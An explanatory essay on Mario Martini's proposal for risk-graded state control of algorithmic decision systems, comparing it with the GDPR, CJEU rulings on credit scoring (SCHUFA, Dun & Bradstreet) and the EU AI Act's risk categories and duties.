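# Mario Martini's proposal for risk-graded control of algorithms and a federal expert agency

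## The problem Martini set out to solve, and the texts that set out the answer

Banks, employers and public authorities use software to judge people. Sometimes the software makes the decision itself, as when an online lender rejects an application within seconds, and sometimes it computes a score or recommendation for a clerk who then decides. The German public-law scholar Mario Martini calls both "algorithm-based decision processes", and between 2017 and 2019 he developed a proposal for how the state should control them. Under his proposal, the duties of the operator (the company or public body that uses the software) would increase with the danger to people's fundamental rights, a few applications would have to pass a check before use, and a federal unit with technical expertise would help existing regulators.

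Martini held a chair in administrative science and public law at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer when he wrote these texts. The work grew out of a project on algorithm control in the "internet of things", which the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection funded. In 2018 and 2019 he also sat on the Data Ethics Commission, the German government's expert commission on data and algorithms. In 2024 he moved to a professorship in law and digitalization at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, according to his staff profile there, *Prof. Mario Martini*.

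### Three texts

Martini's proposal starts with his 2017 article in the *JuristenZeitung*, *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order"). It catalogues legal instruments by whether they take effect before the software goes into use, while it runs, or after it has done harm. A separate chapter covers self-regulation. Martini left it to the legislature to decide which fields are sensitive enough to need regulation and at what level of risk a duty should begin.

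The book *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019) supplies the detailed legal groundwork, for instance on trade secrets and on the information duties in data protection law. Martini's *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes") is an expert opinion for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), dated 1 May 2019. He notes in the first footnote that large parts of it come from the article and the book. The opinion goes beyond the article by working out regulatory thresholds, discussing which institutions should supervise, and sorting the proposals by whether the EU or Germany has the power to enact them.

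Martini took up the institutional question in the opinion, where he argued for a support unit and against a single algorithm authority. His 2017 article does not propose a federal algorithm agency, although he is often said to have called for one that year.

### Three risks

Martini begins with the risk of market power. A company that predicts its customers' wishes well sells more, gathers more data and predicts better still, and network effects and economies of scale speed this up. At worst, he argues, large data companies can keep newcomers out of the market, steer the formation of public opinion and watch people closely. The evidence that they influenced politics was thin at the time, and Martini himself wrote of "rumours" about Facebook's role in the American election campaign. His remedies give market power the least attention and mostly deal with the other two risks, opacity and discrimination.

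Opacity matters because it keeps the person affected from checking whether a decision was lawful. To do that, they would have to know and understand the data, the order of the steps and the weight of each criterion, all of which companies keep secret. Neural networks are even harder to check, because often even their developers can tell only that the system reached a result, not why. Publishing a neural network's code would not solve this, because the code does not show the patterns by which the network decides.

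Martini argues that such programs can discriminate because they look for correlations in past data and then apply a group's probabilities to each of its members. In his example, someone who lives in Neukölln, a poorer district of Berlin, must expect worse terms for credit or for buying on invoice than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg, because of their home address. If the worse terms then hold that person back, the program has helped to entrench the inequality already present in the data.

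Martini backs the example with a newspaper report from 2016, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it operates. Towards the end of the article, he concedes that fears of abuse had so far been more widespread than violations of the law. His case for acting in 2017 was therefore precautionary, which explains why he repeatedly warned against overloading small companies with duties.

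### Why consent does not protect people

Data protection law has traditionally relied heavily on the individual: companies inform people, people consent or refuse, and anyone wronged can complain. Martini argues that this fails because people cannot understand the technology well enough to defend themselves against it, and because even where they could, they mostly do not try. Researchers call the second observation the privacy paradox, since people say they value control over their data and then click through the terms without reading them. Martini quotes the Gospel of Matthew on the willing spirit and the weak flesh, and explains the behaviour in economic terms: people choose convenience because reading pages of terms takes time, while the service is useful at once.

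The same reasoning applies to going to court. A consumer with a small loss and an uncertain case has good reason not to sue, even though society would benefit from a ruling. Martini therefore concludes that the law should treat data protection partly as a collective good. In his view, the state should scrutinise consent terms and control the software itself, rather than leave both to the people whose data are at stake.

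This argument is in some tension with his own remedies, several of which give more information to people who, on his account, do not read it. He saw the problem and wrote that a duty to label software would achieve little if it only added another unread paragraph to the privacy notice, so he wanted simple visual symbols. By 2019 he had moved further towards public control. The legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt had suggested that individuals should be able to contest the conclusions software draws about them, but Martini declined to adopt this as an individual right. He argued that a court can hardly check whether a classification of a person is fair, because that is a value judgement, whereas a supervisory authority can check whether the statistical model behind it is valid.

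### The gap in the GDPR

The EU had already legislated on automated decisions. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. The last exception relies on consent, an instrument that Martini distrusts.

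His main objection concerned the word "solely". In 2017 Martini read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human influence. In the opinion he was a little more careful, saying that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely signs off the computer's result, but not if the human makes a contribution of his or her own. Software that supports such a person therefore falls outside Article 22. On this reading a credit score does too, because it only prepares the bank's decision.

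The GDPR obliges operators to tell people that an automated decision is taking place and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it ties these duties to Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Where Article 22 does not apply, Martini saw no secure duty to disclose either. He contrasted this with securities trading, where EU law imposes algorithm-specific duties even if the software only determines that a human should process an order further, so legislators had already shown that they can regulate decision support.

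Martini found a further gap in the GDPR, concluding that it contains no general duty to give reasons for individual decisions. General information about how a system works does not explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but it is part of the non-binding preamble. Martini gave it little weight because the binding articles do not repeat the phrase and because he read it as covering only people who have already put their own point of view to the operator.

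### What the Court of Justice changed

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since considered both readings, and on both it went further than Martini had thought the law allowed.

The earlier case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, which was in substance Martini's reading of Article 22. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the Wiesbaden Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score is itself a decision.

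The answer in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was yes, on a condition. It was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The Court took the article's three requirements in turn:

- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
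- It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring is profiling by computer, so this was common ground.
- It must affect the person significantly. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

A score therefore counts as an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would not have to explain its method to the applicant, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the method, because it generally does not know it. Two companies could then divide the work and leave the applicant without protection. The Court expressly rejected the view that the score is merely a preparatory act. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and this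 fits Martini's argument about individual vigilance.

Martini's statement of the law therefore no longer holds for credit scores of this kind, although he had seen the danger correctly. The judgment also weakens his argument, made in a 2017 footnote, that Section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which sets conditions for scoring, is contrary to EU law. He argued this partly on the ground that scoring was not an Article 22 decision, so Germany could not use the exception for national legislation. That reason no longer applies to scores on which lenders draw strongly. The Wiesbaden court doubted Section 31 for a different reason, that it regulates only the use of a score and not its calculation, and the CJEU left the question to that court.

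A Bundestag committee later recommended replacing section 31 with a new section 37a on scoring, and parliament passed the bill on 17 April 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The treatment of addresses matters for the resident of Neukölln. Section 31 forbade scores based exclusively on address data but allowed the address as one factor among others, provided that the person had notice. The draft that the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) commented on in February banned address data from scores without exception. Bitkom was right to object that this went well beyond what the SCHUFA judgment required, since the Court had not ruled on addresses, but nothing in the judgment suggests that the legislature cannot go further.

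The later case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone contract for ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused it to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy, and the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that the GDPR's right of access contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court used recital 71, the passage that Martini had set aside, to interpret a binding article.

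The Court held that the operator must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used. A mathematical formula or a description of every computing step is not enough, because neither is intelligible to the person asking. It may be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result. The operator must give this explanation even if the process is technically complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must hand the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. Martini had wanted the legislature to enact similar rules, requiring an account of the guiding principles and confidential inspection where necessary, but no general disclosure of code.

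But the right to an explanation covers only automated decisions within Article 22(1), which leaves a good part of the gap open. Martini cites an Austrian plan for job centres to use software to sort unemployed people by their prospects. If caseworkers nearly always follow the result, the reasoning in SCHUFA probably applies. If they really weigh it against their own impression, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the right to an explanation, however much the software has shaped that impression. The CJEU has not defined the point between these two cases at which caseworkers would be relying "strongly" on the result. Ad Hoc News (2026) reported that in June 2026 judges of Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a preliminary view that calculating a score does not necessarily trigger the full right to information. Judgment was set for 21 October.

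Even where the new rights apply, people have to use them one by one. CK may learn from an explanation that another address would have helped her, but not whether the software treats a whole district worse. Using the rights is also slow. OQ complained in October 2018 and got the CJEU's answer in December 2023. CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU decided in February 2025. Martini had warned in 2017 that a court victory two years after a discriminatory decision can come too late to reveal much about the software, because updates and machine learning will have changed it by then.

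## Sorting applications by risk

Duties to log, test or explain software cost money, and can make networked or self-learning systems uneconomic. Martini therefore rejects what he calls the lawnmower method, which would impose the same duties on every operator that uses an algorithm. In Part C of his 2019 opinion, he works out how the legislature could set regulatory thresholds, the levels of risk at which each duty begins.

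### Why size is a poor guide

The simplest threshold is a number that anyone can look up, such as the number of employees. Article 30(5) of the GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a register of their data processing, unless the processing is regular or risky. Martini objects that staff numbers reflect how many jobs depend on a company, and perhaps how much paperwork it can handle, but not how much data it processes or how sensitive the data are.

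Turnover, which German merger control uses, at least indicates how widely a product has spread, but a company can threaten the privacy of a whole population without billions in revenue. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, did so by exploiting Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Martini would use turnover mainly to exempt small companies from duties that might stifle them.

The number of people affected is a better measure, because the same fault does more damage the more people it reaches. French consumer law, for example, imposes extra duties on online platforms with more than five million visitors a month. But Martini treats this number as one factor among several, because it doesn't show how badly each person may be harmed. Millions of people use a calculator app without any danger to their personal rights, while a robot that moves chemicals and works alongside people can be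 far more dangerous even if only 80 are in use.

### What makes an application sensitive

Martini's main measure is fundamental-rights sensitivity, which is how deeply an application can intrude on interests that the constitution protects. He chooses it because the state's duty to protect those interests is the reason for regulating. The measure also helps justify limits on operators' own rights, including the freedom to carry on a business, because restrictions are easier to justify when the software intrudes more deeply.

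Martini wants special protection where software affects life and health, equal treatment, freedom of opinion or access to a court in addition to data protection. The use of specially protected data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, strongly suggests that an application needs regulation. Data about children also deserve special protection.

Martini also considers whether the software can shut people out of an important area of life, and whether they can go elsewhere. He takes this criterion from the Federal Constitutional Court's case law on football stadium bans, which holds that a private body with enough power to exclude people may have to respect their right to equal treatment. There is less need for regulation where a working market offers plenty of equivalent alternatives. He admits that "important areas of life" is too vague for operators to know whether a duty applies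 to them, so he would use the criterion as a guide for drafting more specific rules.

Credit agencies clearly meet this test. Someone with a bad SCHUFA score will find it very hard or impossible to open a bank account, sign a mobile phone contract or rent a flat, even if the score is bad only because the agency confused them with someone of the same name. Martini concludes that the largest agencies should be legally required to ensure that the criteria in their formulas are compatible with society's values. His reasoning depends on the agencies' power, so it would apply less strongly to a small lender whose rejected customers can easily try another.

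He then approaches the problem from the other side and lists sectors for which the legislature should consider stricter rules:

- health software, and machines such as care robots that can injure people
- scoring by credit agencies, where access to important areas of life depends on it
- essential insurance, including health, car liability and household contents
- technologies that analyse people intensively, such as face recognition, voice assistants and smart-home devices, and personalised digital education
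- autonomous driving
- applications that can shape public opinion, such as social bots and review portals
- selection and monitoring of staff
- close cooperation between people and machines, for example with exoskeletons
- systematic surveillance of public places, and "smart city" schemes
- decisions by public authorities and courts, including software that only supports them

The list is long for an author who warns against overregulation. It includes both Alexa and software for the courts, so Martini judges risk by the general criteria as well as by sector.

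### Probability times severity

Martini uses the standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of harm by its severity. Severity depends on the kind of harm, such as discrimination or hard-to-repair damage to a reputation, and on its extent, including how many people it affects and how long the processing lasts.

An authority would give each factor a value, combine the values into an overall judgement and compare the result with thresholds the legislature had already set. If the application reached a threshold, the authority would examine the burden on the provider, in what Martini calls a reverse impact assessment. It would consider the resources required, whether a start-up could meet the duty in practice, and the danger that trade secrets would leak.

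Martini gives no worked example, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a legislature grades severity and probability from 1 to 5, multiplies them, exempts every application that scores below 4 and applies its strictest duties from 12 upwards. An authority rates a large credit agency at 4 for severity, because a wrong score can keep someone from getting a flat, and at 3 for probability. The agency scores 12, so the strictest duties apply unless the reverse assessment justifies an exception. A large agency would probably not be able to claim that it lacks the resources to comply. It would have a better argument in protecting its trade secrets, but that supports confidential inspection more than an exemption from inspection.

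If the authority had rated the probability at 2, the result would have been 8 and the agency would have avoided the strictest duties. For new software with no record of errors, that rating is largely a guess. Multiplying the ratings also gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5). Martini therefore has good reason to insist that the authority also make a qualitative judgement.

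Operators could also classify their own applications, with a reversed burden of proof or penalties if they got it wrong. That would be quicker and cheaper, but Martini accepts it only for risks that fall below a critical level and do not call for close state supervision.

### The scheme he arrives at

Martini's model for a graded system is medicines law. Germany allows some medicines, such as vitamin preparations, to be sold freely, restricts others to pharmacies, and requires a prescription for the most dangerous. Medicines are classified by their active ingredient. Martini notes that software needs more complex criteria because its uses vary so much.

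Martini's final scheme starts with a negative list of applications that need no additional control. For everything else, a state body first estimates the risk of a typical application, such as scoring or data mining. In a footnote, he offers "high", "considerable" and "low" sensitivity only as examples of possible levels, and a few paragraphs later he writes of reducing "high" sensitivity to "normal", which is not among the three.

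In a second step, the operator can get a lower classification by adding safeguards. It might anonymise most of the data, train the system on synthetic data or avoid using specially protected categories of data. The operator has to prove that the safeguards work, and the lower level takes effect only once the supervisory authority has confirmed it. Martini also proposes penalties for companies that understate their risk deliberately or through gross negligence. The level then determines the operator's duties, which can include compulsory certification or an external audit.

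The opinion ends with a table that matches legal instruments to eleven examples: smart-home applications, entertainment recommendations, individual pricing, review portals, voice assistants, face recognition, job applicant selection, state AI for policing, medical applications, care robots and autonomous vehicles. The table assigns no risk classes. Dashes mark instruments Martini would not apply, and a few entries read "under certain circumstances". He calls the ratings provisional and describes the table as a sketch of a method.

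Credit scoring is missing from the table, although it is one of Martini's main examples in the text. The nearest entry is probably the selection of job applicants, since he writes that software which dominates hiring in a sector has a monopoly position similar to a credit score's. That entry has dashes for only two instruments, approval before use and strict liability. If the analogy holds, a credit agency would face nearly the full range of duties but would not need approval for its formula before using it.

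### Who may fill in the classes

Martini would let the government assign applications to risk classes, or exempt particular sectors, by ordinance, because parliament cannot amend a statute every time a new kind of software appears. Article 80 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows parliament to authorise the government to settle details this way if the statute determines the content, purpose and scope of the power. Environmental law already does this. An ordinance lists the industrial plants that need a permit, and the waste water ordinance has 57 annexes, which cover even wool laundries.

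Martini considers it unconstitutional to hand the task to a commission of technical and ethical experts. Article 80 allows only state bodies to receive the power, because binding rules need an unbroken chain of democratic legitimacy. For the same reason, a statute may refer to a fixed version of a private industrial standard, whose content the legislature knows, but not to the standard "in its current version", which would let a private body change the law later. Experts may still propose classifications, much as Germany's minimum wage commission proposes the wage, as long as the state decides.

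At EU level, the European Commission can fill in the details of a law through delegated acts without changing its essential elements. The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, uses this technique. Article 7 allows the Commission to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, but it can add new uses only within areas the legislature has already chosen.

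### Three other ways to sort

The computer scientists Krafft and Zweig (2019) wrote a second expert opinion for vzbv, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*. That October, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) published a scale of "criticality", its term for an application's potential to cause harm. Their two schemes and the AI Act differ from Martini's in what they measure and in their number of categories.

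| Scheme | What decides the category | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Martini | Fundamental-rights sensitivity, then the operator's safeguards | Exempt applications, then graded levels whose number he leaves open |
| Krafft and Zweig | Potential harm, and the chance of a second assessment | Classes 0 to 4, from no permanent duties to no use of learning systems |
| Data Ethics Commission | Potential for harm | Levels 1 to 5, from no special measures to a full or partial ban |
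| AI Act | Practices, products and uses defined in the law | Prohibited practices, high-risk systems, cases with transparency duties, and the rest |

Krafft and Zweig place each application on a matrix. One axis shows the harm from wrong decisions to individuals and to society. The other shows how easily a person can get a second assessment, from a competitor or a human official. They put clothing advertisements in class 0, Google's search engine in class 1, personalised job advertisements in class 2 and the targeting of election advertising in class 3.

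The separate entry for society covers harm that individual complaints would miss. A survey found that Ryanair seated 35% of customers apart from their group if they did not pay extra, against an average of 18% across airlines. For each passenger this is an annoyance, but a Royal Aeronautical Society study found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, possibly against the flow, and can slow everyone down.

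This matrix has no separate axis for probability, which avoids some of the guesswork in Martini's formula. Krafft and Zweig acknowledge that rating harm still requires judgement, since China's government would rate the harm from its planned citizen score much lower than they do. They propose workshops in which the interested parties would agree on a position. They also assume the worst about systems that outsiders cannot examine. Google's search engine stays in class 1 because search results donated by more than 4,000 volunteers in 2017 showed little personalisation. Facebook's news feed, which researchers could hardly test in this way, goes into class 2. This gives companies a reason to open their systems to inspection.

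They describe the harm from a wrong credit score as potentially "existential" for the individual and considerable for the economy, but don't assign credit scoring to a risk class. It belongs towards the high-risk corner of the matrix because people have few alternatives to a dominant credit agency.

The Data Ethics Commission treats AI as only one variety of algorithmic system, so its five levels also apply to conventional software. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the digital industry association Bitkom complained that the scheme attributed potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and predicted overregulation and useless bureaucracy. The example is weak, because a drinks machine would fall into the lowest level, which carries no special duties. Bitkom would have a stronger case about the middle levels, where a company has to work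 out which level applies before it knows its duties.

The AI Act spares companies some of this work by listing the cases. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including some forms of social scoring and manipulation. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A system is also high-risk, in principle, if its use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and the courts. Article 50 adds transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the categories are not separate levels, although popular accounts often draw them as a four-level pyramid.

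Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act therefore reaches the same result as Martini for the large agencies, and goes further by including small lenders. Its insurance coverage is narrower, limited to risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, whereas Martini also listed car liability and household contents. The Act also applies only to AI. Martini would count a points table that bank staff drew up by hand as an algorithm-based decision process, but it would probably fall outside the Act, however much harm it did.

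An exception in Article 6(3) is important for decision support. It allows a provider to conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes and documents this assessment itself, even though these are the sensitive fields where Martini did not want to rely on self-classification. But the exception never applies to systems that profile people. The Court of Justice confirmed in the SCHUFA case that credit scoring is profiling, so a credit agency cannot avoid the high-risk classification by calling its score merely preparatory.

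### Resemblance and influence

The EU's AI Act resembles Martini's scheme. Both grade duties by risk, use lists that the executive can update, and reserve the heaviest burdens for a minority of applications. The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Martini's documented influence is more modest, but his influence on the position of the consumer organisation vzbv is well established. vzbv's *Algorithmic Decision Making for the Benefit of Consumers* (2019) describes itself as the outcome of a debate and of two expert opinions, one by Martini and one by Krafft and Zweig. It calls for open positive and negative lists, as Martini had, and for approval before use in fields such as healthcare and self-driving vehicles.

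The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020 mentioned the five-level scheme of Germany's Data Ethics Commission while warning that separate national rules could fragment the single market. The white paper itself proposed a simpler division into high-risk applications and all others. Martini was a member of the Data Ethics Commission, but his membership does not show that the five levels were his idea.

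Earlier EU law explains much of the resemblance. Product safety law had long required stricter checks for more dangerous goods, and the GDPR already tied some duties to risk. Martini cites the GDPR's lists of processing that does or does not need an impact assessment as a model for his own lists. Two people working from the same legislation could arrive at similar schemes independently.

### Models without a fixed use

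All these schemes depend heavily on what the software is for. Krafft and Zweig show that the same recommendation method is harmless when it selects clothing advertisements but can be dangerous when it promotes untested medical treatments to vulnerable people. But a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single use to classify, since it can draft recipes, rank job applicants and summarise medical files. If regulation applies only to individual uses, the developer may escape it, while the employer or clinic has to answer for a model that it did not build and cannot examine. A defect in the model may also recur in thousands of applications that each look minor.

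Martini's opinion has no separate answer to this. His list includes technologies that are powerful across many uses, such as face recognition, but his scheme starts from typical applications.

The AI Act addresses the problem by adding a second classification system for the models themselves. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

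Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The provider must then notify the European Commission under Article 52. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or tampering.

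The classification by use still applies alongside these rules. A company that adapts a general-purpose system to rank job applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. This legally closes much of the gap, but an authority may never learn that a personnel department has started pasting job applications into a chatbot.

Martini's objection to using staff numbers and turnover can also be raised against the computation threshold. The threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly, and a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model below it. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, taking account of factors such as the number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

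## Choosing controls before, during and after use

Once the legislature has graded an application, it must decide what the operator has to do. Martini offers a toolkit of instruments for this.

A fictional example shows how these controls work together. Suppose a credit agency wants to add to its formula the number of times a person has moved house in the past five years. In its records, people who moved often also defaulted more often. Banks, landlords and phone companies buy the resulting score.

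### Labels and impact assessments

The agency would first have to make sure people know about the score. The GDPR requires this only for fully automated decisions. Martini would extend the duty to every application that is sensitive for fundamental rights, including loans that depend on a score. He would also make it compulsory to use standard icons, which are optional under the GDPR. He suggests a traffic-light scale modelled on energy labels and restaurant hygiene ratings.

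The legal informatics scholars Schweighofer and Sorge and their colleagues had examined many of the same instruments in an October 2018 study, *Technische und rechtliche Betrachtungen algorithmischer Entscheidungsverfahren*. According to Martini, they supported the wider labelling duty but were critical about what a label should contain. This is a difficulty because applicants can learn from a red light that the score matters, but not whether it is right. The label is useful mainly because people need to know that a score exists before they can challenge it.

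Article 26 of the AI Act now imposes a similar duty. Deployers (those who use an AI system professionally) must inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Martini had found no such duty for decision support in the GDPR.

His second instrument is a broader impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires one for risky data processing, but Martini reads it as covering only the consequences for data protection. On this reading, our agency must examine how it handles the records of people's moves, but not what happens to someone who cannot rent a flat because of them. The reading is debatable, since Article 35(7) requires an assessment to cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms". Martini wants the law to expressly include property, health and other interests.

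He would also make operators publish the results, perhaps in a public register like those for the risk analyses of medicines, with legitimate trade secrets removed. He considered sparing smaller firms by requiring publication only when the GDPR requires a company to consult the authority, but he had doubts because people should be able to learn about a service's risks before it dominates the market.

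Article 27 of the AI Act requires only some deployers, including public bodies and those who use AI to assess creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They must send the results to the authority. The public gets at most a summary, and only from public bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. This saves work but could encourage the narrow view that Martini criticised.

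### The "Algorithmen-TÜV"

A state check before use is the most demanding of the proposals. In 2017 Martini called it an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the inspection organisations that test German cars, and cited a newspaper article by Jörg Dräger with almost the same title.

The inspectors would read the program code where the software follows fixed rules, and check that the system uses its data correctly. For software that learns, they would check whether the training process met standard requirements, because the training material shapes the patterns the software will later find. In our agency's case, they might find that the records count a student's move between two rooms in the same hall of residence as a change of address.

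In 2017 Martini wanted the check to be mandatory in principle for software used by public authorities. Private firms would need it only in especially sensitive fields, or where other important interests were at risk of serious damage.

By 2019 he was more cautious. Martini now wrote that market approval usually goes too far, because the paperwork can hold back useful products. He considered it potentially appropriate in three situations:

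- when the administration uses software to examine and allocate benefits, such as university places, welfare payments and subsidies
- when an application can seriously harm fundamental rights, and health in particular, as a care robot can
- when it can substantially affect elections or the formation of public opinion

For public authorities, the general rule of 2017 thus now covered fewer cases. But the table at the end of the opinion does not exclude approval for face recognition or AI in policing, so the three situations are probably not a complete list. Our agency could probably still introduce its new formula without approval.

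EU law also limits what Germany could do alone. Martini concludes that the GDPR prevents a member state from requiring approval for data processing in general. A member state could still require approval to protect other interests, as with medical software or automated driving.

Martini argues that approval before use is never enough by itself, even where it is justified, because learning software changes afterwards. He compares such programs to chameleons and says operators must keep checking them. In 2019 he applied the same reasoning to private certification and preferred continuous audits throughout a system's life. The comparison with car inspection supports him, since German cars normally must be reinspected every two years.

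### Most providers assess themselves

The AI Act also requires a check before use, called a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, the provider (usually the developer) carries out this assessment itself in most of the areas listed in Annex III. It examines its own quality management and technical documentation, declares that the system meets the requirements and affixes the CE mark. It must also register the system in an EU database under Article 49, but no authority has to approve the system before it goes into use.

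Biometric systems are the exception because they may need an assessment by a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that the state has authorised to test products. The European Union confirms in the recitals of the Omnibus that the designation of these bodies currently concerns only biometrics among the Annex III systems.

The AI Act is therefore more lenient than Martini's proposal in two of his three situations. Providers assess their own systems for allocating welfare benefits and for influencing elections, although Martini could envisage state approval for these. In the third situation, health, many AI-based medical devices need an outside assessment under product law. Care robots may count as medical devices or as machinery, depending on their purpose. The European Union has moved the detailed AI requirements for machinery from the AI Act into the machinery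 rules, which the Commission must now supplement.

Article 43 also requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment, so it does not have to start again each time the system learns something. The difficulty is that the provider itself describes which changes it expects.

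### Duties while the software runs

Martini uses existing law on algorithmic trading, in which computers place orders for securities, as a model for controls during use. He points out that German trading firms must label such orders, document their systems and give the supervisor information about them. In the United States, a central system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, has monitored the capital markets since November 2018. He considers automated real-time supervision conceivable in other especially sensitive fields.

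These rules show that companies can keep logs of fast, complicated software and let supervisors inspect it. They are less helpful for noticing errors. A faulty trading program tends to show up quickly in prices or losses, whereas nobody sees all the tenants who were refused a flat because of a faulty score.

Martini would begin with the model behind the decision. An operator should use only criteria that are demonstrably relevant and legally permissible, and should be able to prove a valid statistical connection between the data and the conclusion. He gives the example of a website that treats slow mouse movements as a sign of dissatisfaction, though the customer may be tired or have a slow computer. Our agency would have to show that frequent moves help to predict default, and how uncertain the prediction is. The standard would be stricter for decisions with more serious consequences.

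Martini prefers this to a broader ban. One could extend Article 22 of the GDPR to decisions that rest "predominantly" on automated processing, but he thinks a general ban on profiling would go too far.

A valid criterion can still discriminate. If software finds that the best-rated employees work the longest hours, using that finding will put women at a disadvantage, because more women than men work part-time. Martini would therefore require operators to select and check their training data with this risk in mind. He also suggests extending Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) to algorithmic decisions, either in general or only in selected cases, such as consumer contracts based on a score. He leans towards caution because some people have abused the AGG by bringing claims only for the compensation.

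Sensitive applications would also need a risk management system, which looks for signs of error and can refer a case to a human. Above a certain size and sensitivity, the operator would have to name a person responsible for it. Martini compares this person to an insurance company's actuary. The person would need to understand statistics and computing, report errors inside the company and press for corrections, and he or she might be personally liable.

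Logging makes it possible to reconstruct what the software did. The objection about cost is strongest here, and Martini concedes that full logs of networked or learning systems can be extremely expensive. He would adjust the duty to the sensitivity and scale of the business and add exceptions for hardship. As an alternative for less sensitive fields, he proposed in 2019 that the operator decide how much to log, but have to prove in court that the system worked lawfully if the claimant presents signs that it did not. A small lender could save money by logging less and accept the risk of being unable to prove this.

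The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover much of the same ground.

| Martini's control | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically valid model | Data quality (Article 10) and accuracy (Article 15) | No express duty to justify each criterion |
| Risk management | Risk management throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Falls on the provider more than on the user |
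| Named responsible person | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | No equivalent of the liable risk manager |
| Logging | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Companies must keep them for at least six months |

The provider must also prepare technical documentation under Article 11 and instructions for deployers under Article 13. An agency that develops and runs its own scoring system would normally be both provider and deployer, so it could not shift duties to someone else. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the standard limitation period in German civil law, which is three years.

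### Control algorithms and a live test interface

A supervisor can also judge software by its results. Martini proposes control algorithms, which search a system's decisions for anomalies and generally use the same statistical methods as the system. They can show which factors most influence the decisions and whether the software behaves as the operator claims.

Suppose a control algorithm compares two groups of 10,000 people with similar repayment records, one from an ethnic minority and one from the majority. Under the new formula, 18% of the minority group and 12% of the majority group fall below the score banks require for a loan. This difference gives the supervisor reason to check whether the number of moves is a proxy for ethnic origin, though it does not prove unlawful discrimination.

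The comparison works only if somebody knows people's ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The EU's Omnibus later extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. They may use the data only if alternatives such as synthetic data would not work, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A supervisor running the comparison itself would probably need a separate legal basis.

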